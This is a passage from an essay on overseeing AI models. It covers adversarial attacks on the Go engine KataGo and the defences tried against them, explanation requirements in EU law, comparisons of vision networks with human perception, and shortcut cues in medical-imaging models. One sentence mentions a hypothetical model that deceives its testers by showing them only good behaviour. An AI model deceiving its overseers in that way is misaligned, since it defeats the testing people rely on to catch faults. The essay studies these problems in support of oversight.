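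KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a new version using a little search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps of search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

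| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat by increasing the computation needed for a successful attack. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any one fixed attack took little computation, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

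KataGo is a difficult case for both sides. Adversarial testing exposed the weakness after years of play by enthusiasts and professionals had not, so a long record of success was poor evidence about the worst case. But looking inside the network had not exposed it either. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer that responded differently to rings of stones, and they knew where to look only because they already had the attack.

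People understood the fault, but that didn't fix it. They can explain the trick to a beginner in a few words, and the beginner can then avoid it, whereas KataGo kept losing to variations that look almost the same to a person. The developer had suggested that convolutional networks use local information to judge whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause. People could easily describe this fault because the model was missing a cue that they learn easily. They might find it much harder to describe a fault in a cue they don't share.

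How much this matters in practice depends on the risk of deliberate evasion or deception. A fraudster may well study a bank's model for weaknesses, but a scanner used to detect tumours faces no such risk. In Amodei's example of deception, the model itself causes the difficulty, and even a determined tester may see only its good behaviour.

### Whether reasons help people decide

Anyone who wants overseers to have reasons they can follow must assume that such reasons improve people's decisions. The evidence for this is mixed. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, concludes that explanations may increase clinicians' trust, decrease it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the explanations are presented and interpreted. More trust would be an improvement only if it rose mainly when the model was right.

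*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is optimistic that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate when they work with a model. Véliz and colleagues are more cautious, and wonder whether transparency would offer at least some protection against people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The two views are compatible, because explanations can improve decisions without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. Unfaithful explanations are a particular problem for an auditor looking for faults.

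Clinicians disagree about what they need in order to trust an AI system. In the interviews on rare diseases reported in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, one participant would trust an AI system as they would a new heart drug, given a good randomised trial. Many others said they would need some knowledge of how the algorithm works.

Human experts can't always supply the reasons that Rudin wants from models. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may rely on associations they can't put into words, and the explanation they give afterwards may not be the real one. Experts in other fields can explain their judgements better, as the Go players did with the rings of stones. A hospital that already accepts unexplained judgement from its doctors needs another reason to refuse it from a model. One such reason is that a single model can repeat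 the same mistake in every hospital that installs it. But this is as much a reason to test the model more widely as to demand that people can understand it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote suggests a more practical standard for medicine. Opacity is a problem to the extent that it prevents people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or combining its advice well with a clinician's judgement. By this standard, the postal district matters because it predicts where the model will fail, and the charge missing from COMPAS matters because a judge has to consider it separately. A cue nobody can name might cause neither problem if the model has passed tests in many settings and clinicians know when to overrule it.

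### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Three of its articles are relevant to this dispute.

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. They need to include information for explaining its output only where applicable.
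- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system.
- Article 86 gives people whom certain high-risk decisions significantly affect a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

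The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

People can already demand explanations under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice gave a partial answer in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer in Austria after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither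 a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must be faithful, since a convincing account of a different procedure would not satisfy them. But the court also said it might be enough to tell customers how much different personal data would have changed the result. Rudin considers explanations of this kind inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help anyone weigh facts that the model leaves out.

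None of these rules requires a model to use human cues. A lender whose model added up 10,000 faint cues could try to satisfy Articles 13 and 14 by documenting the model's tested accuracy and limits and by giving trained staff the power to overrule it. The lender would have more difficulty explaining to a customer why it had refused a loan. The formula would not be an adequate answer, and a list of tiny changes to thousands of numbers would be accurate but useless. The law requires information that people can use, and for decisions about individuals, this information is much easier to provide when the model relies on cues people recognise.

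## Do more accurate vision models see more like people?

If models came to rely on human cues as they improved, they would become easier to oversee without anyone working on the problem. Vision is the best field for testing whether this happens, because researchers can compare hundreds of networks of differing accuracy with extensive data on how people recognise pictures. Accuracy here usually means the share of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, for which a network's first choice of class is correct.

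In early studies, networks that classified images better also predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains better. Later studies disagree about whether this trend continued, and the trend depends heavily on what researchers compare.

### Which parts of a picture matter

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares 84 networks with maps of the image regions that people find useful for recognising an object. Most of the maps come from ClickMe, a game in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to recognise the object from them as quickly as possible. Each map shows how likely a player is to select each pixel. ClickMe covers 196,499 photographs, but the partner is a neural network, so players may have learned to pick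 parts that helped the network. Both players are people in a related game, Clicktionary, but it covers only 200 photographs.

To make a comparable map for a network, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. They ranked the pixels in both maps by importance and measured the correlation between the rankings. To measure how well people agree with one another, they split the players into random halves, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided every network's score by this figure, so 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree among themselves.

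The highest score was 38%, for a convolutional network called DenseNet121, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of the photographs correctly, scored 22%. BagNet33 scored the same, although it classifies only 63% correctly and analyses a photograph in patches 33 pixels wide. People mostly chose animals' faces and the parts that make an object usable, such as the spade of a shovel, while the networks responded more to the surroundings.

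Even the peak match with people is low. People tend to mark near the middle of the picture, so the average of all the ClickMe maps predicts individual maps fairly well without using what a photograph shows. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat this average map.

Fel and colleagues found the same decline with the Clicktionary maps and in a timed experiment, where 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal and saw only some of the important pixels. The experiment partly answers the worry that people mark the parts they consider important rather than the parts they use. It doesn't show that the networks' maps accurately show what the networks use.

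Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the comparison with newer networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. An adversarially trained network now matched people best, at about 50%, and agreement again dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Linsley and Serre also worked on the 2022 study, so this is not an independent replication.

### Activity in the visual brain

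Another comparison uses recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, and fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network. They test the formula on pictures they held back, and the network's score is the result for its best layer.

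On Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well networks predict neurons' responses, scores rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the responses. Linsley and colleagues found that scores then fell as accuracy rose further. They saw a similar reversal among several hundred networks from a standard library. EVA-02, from 2023, belongs to a family of networks that beat people on ImageNet, yet it predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

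The second result rests on a narrow set of recordings, which Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had already used to compare 135 networks in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. The recordings came from face-selective brain areas in two monkeys, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures. But the monkeys looked at many different points in each picture, so the researchers could work out which parts made the neurons respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and surroundings associated with faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background, which fits the finding from the ClickMe maps.

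The cause of the decline is unclear. Below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data predicted the neurons better. Above it, neither the number of parameters or layers, the variety of the training data, nor the type of network explained why some networks predicted the neurons better than others. The trend lines also follow only the networks that predicted best at each level of accuracy. The evidence that greater accuracy no longer makes networks more like the brain is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger size makes them less like it.

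Brain scans of people show the opposite trend. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used networks to predict responses to natural photographs in fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. Among networks of the ConvNeXt design, those with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the scans better. In some higher visual areas, the median network reached about 60% of the best score that the noise in the scans allows. Across 51 networks of four designs, the link was weaker but statistically significant. ConvNeXt networks score above 70% on ImageNet, the range where agreement with monkey neurons declines.

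Yu and colleagues report better predictions from both larger networks and larger training sets. Their ranking for one body-selective area suggests that the data matter more. The top five networks were all trained on an enlarged ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, while among those trained only on the standard 1,000 classes, the "tiny" ConvNeXt ranked above the "large" one. The conflict with the monkey results may also come from the measurements, because each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons. A network could predict that average well and still miss what single neurons respond to.

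Both kinds of study fit each network to the brain data before scoring it, which makes their rankings less reliable. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, demonstrated this problem by fitting 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. They used each fitted model to generate artificial answers, then refitted all 20 models from scratch to those answers. The model that had produced the answers should have predicted them best, but it did so in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with 4.2 million answers to learn from, where guessing would have been right 5% of the time. If millions of judgements don't reliably identify the right model, small differences between networks on 28 pictures deserve little weight.

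### Shape and texture

A network that responds to a cat's body might be using its outline or its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which these cues conflict. A program kept the contours of one object and replaced its surface with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers showed the images, which covered 16 everyday categories, to four convolutional networks and to people, who saw each one for 300 milliseconds.

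When an answer matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four, was the closest to people. These percentages exclude the many answers from both people and networks that matched neither cue.

The training photographs explain much of the networks' preference for texture. A network limited to patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an object's shape, had the right class among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The same kind of network, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, scored only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape 81% of the time, so the network's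 design does not prevent it from using shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflicting images also included colour and fragments of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to detect. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape. More generally, a network's choice between two conflicting cues does not necessarily show which one it depends on in an ordinary photograph.

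Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using 800 photographs and 20 human participants. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape, such as the contour of an ear, by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with captions.

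| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The shuffling result supports this, because squares about 37 pixels wide keep fine texture intact, and a network that used only fine texture should have still classified the shuffled images well. Comparisons between the columns are less reliable. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape, so shuffling could be expected to lower accuracy more. Shuffling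 also creates artificial edges between the squares. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that the ResNet-50 with basic training loses more accuracy than people do, whichever cue is weakened.

The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. Part of the dispute is about what to call small-scale structure, since Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture even though each bottle has a shape. Both studies found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on such structure far more than people do.

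Burgert and colleagues found that newer models were generally closer to people. Modern training more than doubled the share of its accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted, and CLIP came close to people in every column. But EfficientNet, another fairly recent design, kept only 24.0% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. The cues that networks relied on also varied with the type of image. A ResNet-50 relied more on colour in medical images, and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing areas have no characteristic outline. Pushing such networks towards shape to make them more human might remove useful information.

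### Which mistakes they share

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added blur or noise. Several people saw exactly the same images, so the researchers could compare mistakes picture by picture. They used a measure called error consistency:

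κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each misclassify 10 of 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, they both misclassify one image on average, and e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they both misclassify five images, each is wrong alone on another five, so o is 0.90 and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If all ten errors fall on the same images, κ is 1.

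The best models were more accurate than people on most of the altered sets, although people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The models made different errors from people but mostly agreed with one another, even when some had learned from labels and others without them. Models trained on ten to a thousand times more data were often more consistent with people, though not on every set of images. Linsley and colleagues, who argue that newer networks are worse models of vision, accept that error patterns have become more human-like.

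Some of these images are so distorted that people can only guess, so agreement about them means little. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) graded each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy, left out those that lowered it to chance, and reanalysed the remaining data in *Do machines fail like humans?* People still agreed more with one another than with almost any model. Models that combine vision and language, such as CLIP, came closest overall.

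The ranking of the other models depended on how severely the images were distorted. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were often at least as accurate on clear images. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and for some types of distortion the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero. An average over all the images would hide this reversal. Xu and colleagues also found that when a person and a model were both wrong about a moderately distorted image, they fairly often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that some of the same cues mislead both.

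Xu and colleagues connect human-like errors with trustworthiness because people can predict them more easily. But a person checking the model's answers is less likely to catch such errors. In the example above, a person who judges all 100 images independently would correctly judge nine of the ten images the model gets wrong if their errors were unrelated, but only five at a consistency of 0.44. If a hospital has a doctor read every scan alongside the model, it therefore benefits from a model that makes different mistakes from the doctor's, provided the doctor reaches a judgement before seeing the model's answer. Where nobody reviews most cases, predictable errors may be more useful.

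### Which objects belong together

Avitan and Golan took their odd-one-out judgements, which show which objects people consider alike, from a collection of about 4.7 million answers by some 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares these judgements with networks trained to sort ImageNet images into 2 to 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000.

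To make the coarse classes, they took the representations of the photographs from an existing network such as CLIP and found the direction along which these varied most. They split the photographs at the median along this direction to get two classes, then split them again along the second and third directions to get eight, each a very mixed collection. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels, keeping the design and training procedure the same. To score a network, they ranked all pairs of objects by how different their representations were and correlated this ranking with the one from the human judgements. This method doesn't refit the network, so it avoids the problem that Avitan and Golan identified.

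A simple network trained on eight classes matched the human judgements better than the same design trained on 1,000 classes, and did so for 82% of the individual objects. It also beat every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, both large models trained on far more pictures. A network trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, still agreed with people better than one trained on all the photographs with 1,000 classes. Networks trained on eight classes also matched higher visual areas of human and monkey brains at least as well as networks trained on 1,000.

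Coarse classes based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, matched the brain poorly. But eight classes that the researchers defined by hand produced closer agreement with human judgements than the usual 1,000. These classes combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoors or outdoors.

The eight-class network never learned to distinguish spaniels from terriers, so its closer agreement with people did not come from better recognition. The test probably favours this network, because three objects drawn at random from 1,854 often include one from a different broad category, such as an animal among vehicles. Judgements about three breeds of dog might favour a network trained on finer categories. Agreement about groups also doesn't show which cues produced them, as with the cows on grass and the camels on sand.

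### Why the results conflict

The image regions a model relies on, the errors it makes and the way it groups objects are separate properties, and the same change in training can affect them differently. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the texture of the fur on their faces. A map of the regions it relies on would agree well with people's maps, because people also choose the face, but the network would make mistakes that people don't whenever blur removed the texture.

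Adversarially trained networks are more human-like in the regions and shapes they use, but not in how they cope with distortion or how well they predict neurons. One of them best matched the ClickMe maps in the 2025 comparison. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training also made networks choose shape more often in the conflicting images, as people do. Yet the same training made them worse at recognising randomly degraded images, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. In the 2023 study of monkey neurons, adversarial training made no difference to the trade-off between accuracy and neural prediction.

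"More accurate" can also mean different things depending on the test images. A network can raise its ImageNet score by using more shortcuts, such as backgrounds and watermarks, which people mostly ignore. Sketches and silhouettes remove many of these cues, so accuracy on them is better evidence that a network can recognise the object itself. This may partly explain why researchers who rank networks by ImageNet accuracy report growing differences from people, while those who test networks on altered images report a narrowing gap.

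## Medical images: real signals or artefacts?

When a medical model relies on a cue that doctors don't use, the cue may be a sign of disease that they missed, or it may be an artefact of how hospitals make and store images. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them.

Most of these studies report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

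### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. They trained pneumonia detectors on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from a hospital network in Indiana for testing.

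Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. About nine in ten images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten without it came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test images.

A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on the combined test images. It scored lower on each source alone, 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, because recognising the hospital no longer helped. On images from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

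To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from the same two sources | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
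| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the diagnosis correlated with the hospital, the better the network seemed to perform on images from the same sources. The decline at Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. They suspect it was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images.

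A lower score at a new hospital is not enough to tell which cue failed, or even whether a cue was responsible. Mount Sinai's labels counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the differences between hospitals may come from the labels. The network trained on both sources had a misleading score of 0.931, but it may still have been the best of the three. At Indiana it scored higher than the networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) and NIH alone (0.725), although these estimates are imprecise.

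### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported accurate COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The 408 positive images in their first data set came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to separate the two classes.

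Their attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, arrows and image edges. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, about four changed the odds more than the marker swap did for the negative image, and none did for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

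These edits show that the networks responded to markers and positioning, but not how much their accuracy depended on either. The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. The drop persisted when they used simpler models and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also occurred in networks trained on a second data set, whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain.

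A shortcut can also work at hospitals where the network was not trained. Networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if COVID-19 were more common in one sex everywhere, sex would improve predictions everywhere. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then pass tests at many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who don't yet have a tube. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They partly inferred this, because they measured the half of performance that disappeared at new hospitals but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts that still worked.

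The value of an external test also depends on how much the new hospital differs from those that supplied the training data. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a finding that imaging data in AI articles from 2015 to 2019 came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 other US states.

Developers can look for some shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative cases, the data contain that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes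 free software that summarises large collections and selects images for people to check, though such tools can find only the kinds of problem they are designed to detect.

### Race recognition and the explanations researchers excluded

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the source used in training, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on X-rays from other sources. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, X-rays of the hand and neck, and, less accurately, mammograms (0.81).

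The networks didn't depend on features specific to one hospital. The researchers then tested whether known differences between groups of patients could explain the result.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the recorded diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
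| Different diseases | Give the network only X-rays with no recorded abnormality | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |

The signal was also spread across the image. Removing any one square of a 3-by-3 grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as informative as the whole image. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment still recognised race.

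Heavy damage to the images weakened the signal but did not remove it. The AUC was above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise, and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur. Even with images of 4 by 4 pixels, performance was better than chance. When a filter removed everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, yet networks trained on them still performed well.

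These tests rule out the recorded measurements as a full explanation, but not anatomy. Body-mass index is one number, whereas an X-ray shows how fat, muscle and bone are distributed. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that the bone test may also have left some bone visible. They also trained a network on a data set in which diseases were equally distributed, and the AUC was only 0.75. Selecting patients this way may have left fewer training images, which could explain some of the drop, but disease might contribute more than the other tests suggest.

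If a suspected cue is in one place, like the source tag on the horse pictures, removing it is a good test of whether the model uses it. The test works less well when information is spread across the image, because the model can still make the prediction from what remains, as the classifier with 10,000 faint cues could. Gichoya and colleagues therefore doubt that developers could make a medical model "colour-blind" by deleting the features that reveal race. They recommend measuring how a model performs for each group and designing it to produce equal outcomes.

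### Camera settings as part of the cue

Gichoya and colleagues took the networks' success at other hospitals as evidence that the networks were not relying on local differences in how staff image patients of different races. They also presumed that two of the sources had imaged all patients in the same way. But a habit shared by many hospitals, such as using portable scanners for certain patients, can leave the same trace in images from all of them.

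Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take an X-ray affect a model's predictions of race. Reducing their influence also reduced underdiagnosis bias, which is a model's tendency to declare ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. The settings are therefore part of the cue, but not necessarily all of it.

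Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the picture and kept only the number of pixels at each brightness level. These counts contain no shapes but still contained information about race, so at least some of the signal doesn't require recognising anatomy. However, brightness depends on the patient's body, the machine and the software, so the result doesn't separate physical differences from technical ones. Imaging the same patients with different settings would separate them better.

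Race recognition may also work differently in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks analysing heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions. Their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that these predictions relied on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

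### Showing physicians what would change the answer

An attribution map can show that a model used the skin around a mole, but not whether the colour, the hair or the lighting mattered. A counterfactual image may reveal which of these mattered, because it shows how the picture would have to change to alter the model's answer.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps.

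1. For each classifier, they trained a generative model, which produces images, to make realistic versions of a photograph that the classifier would call benign or malignant. They designed its training so that it would change only what affected the classifier's answer.
2. They discarded pairs that failed to produce the intended answers or contained visible faults.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. They named every difference they noticed in their own words.
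4. The team counted how often each difference appeared and whether it usually made the answer more benign or more malignant.

All five classifiers relied heavily on how dark the lesion was. Four treated darker lesions as more dangerous, as dermatologists do, but one did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope, a type of image it had not trained on. The classifiers also used cues outside the lesion, including hair, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole image. A pinker image made one classifier more likely to predict cancer and another less likely.

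Colour is easy to change precisely, so the team shifted the tint of 20,260 images. The classifiers' outputs changed in the directions expected from the counterfactual images. This is strong evidence that tint affects them, but the researchers had no reliable way to make similar edits for most of the other cues.

Physicians can recognise a familiar sign or an obvious artefact in such images, but they can't tell from the images alone whether an unfamiliar sign is related to disease. They may also miss a cue they have no word for, as the researchers acknowledge, so the method is least useful for the cues that are hardest to oversee. The generated images can also combine separate causes. The malignant version often had darker skin around the lesion, which could represent either skin tone or poor lighting.

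Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies a similar method to several kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays used to predict race. A panel from several disciplines examined the images so that the study's hypotheses could include social causes as well as biological ones. The proposed causes remain hypotheses until somebody tests them on patients.

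Later studies have tried to check the generated images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), experts could not distinguish generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could identify generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) gave edited images of colorectal tumours to three independently trained classifiers, and all three changed their predictions in the intended direction. The edits therefore did not just exploit a weakness specific to the original model. However, independent models trained on images from the same collection could still rely on the same shortcut, so their agreement does not prove that the cue is biological.

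### The search for a biological mechanism

A known mechanism makes it much more plausible that a cue is real. Hearts change with age and differ between the sexes in ways that ultrasound can measure, so it isn't surprising that networks can predict age and sex from heart videos. The usual ultrasound measurements differ little between racial groups, which fits the networks' poorer results when predicting race.

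Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain how networks predict race from chest X-rays, but have confirmed none. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. A network that predicts race may therefore combine physical differences with the effects of living conditions, medical care and equipment. A search for one biological sign might fail even if all of these differences and effects are real.

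A cue may be a real signal even if nobody can find a mechanism for it, just as aspirin worked before doctors understood how. Networks can recognise sex from retinal photographs, which doctors had not thought possible. But people can also easily mistake an artefact for a real signal, because they can invent a plausible biological story for almost any pattern. It is better to test the pattern on independent patients, as researchers did with the tumour cells next to fat.

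### Why a real cue may be unacceptable

Race recognition is a risk because a diagnostic model might use a patient's race in its diagnosis. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. In a group where 20% have the disease, a patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of having the disease. In a group where 5% have it, the chance is 17%. If a hospital investigates only patients with a risk above 30%, it will follow up the first patient and send the second home, although their X-rays look the same.

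Both risk estimates could be correct on average, yet everyone in the second group who had the disease and this shadow would miss further tests because the disease is less common in their group. If the recorded rate was lower because doctors had missed the disease in the past, the model would repeat their mistakes, and tests against the same records would not reveal this. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that wrongly classifying patients as healthy can leave them without treatment when they most need it.

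Using a patient's group membership isn't always wrong. Doctors often consider age, and may have good medical reasons to. A hospital can openly discuss whether to use a recorded age, but it may not know that a model is inferring race from an X-ray.

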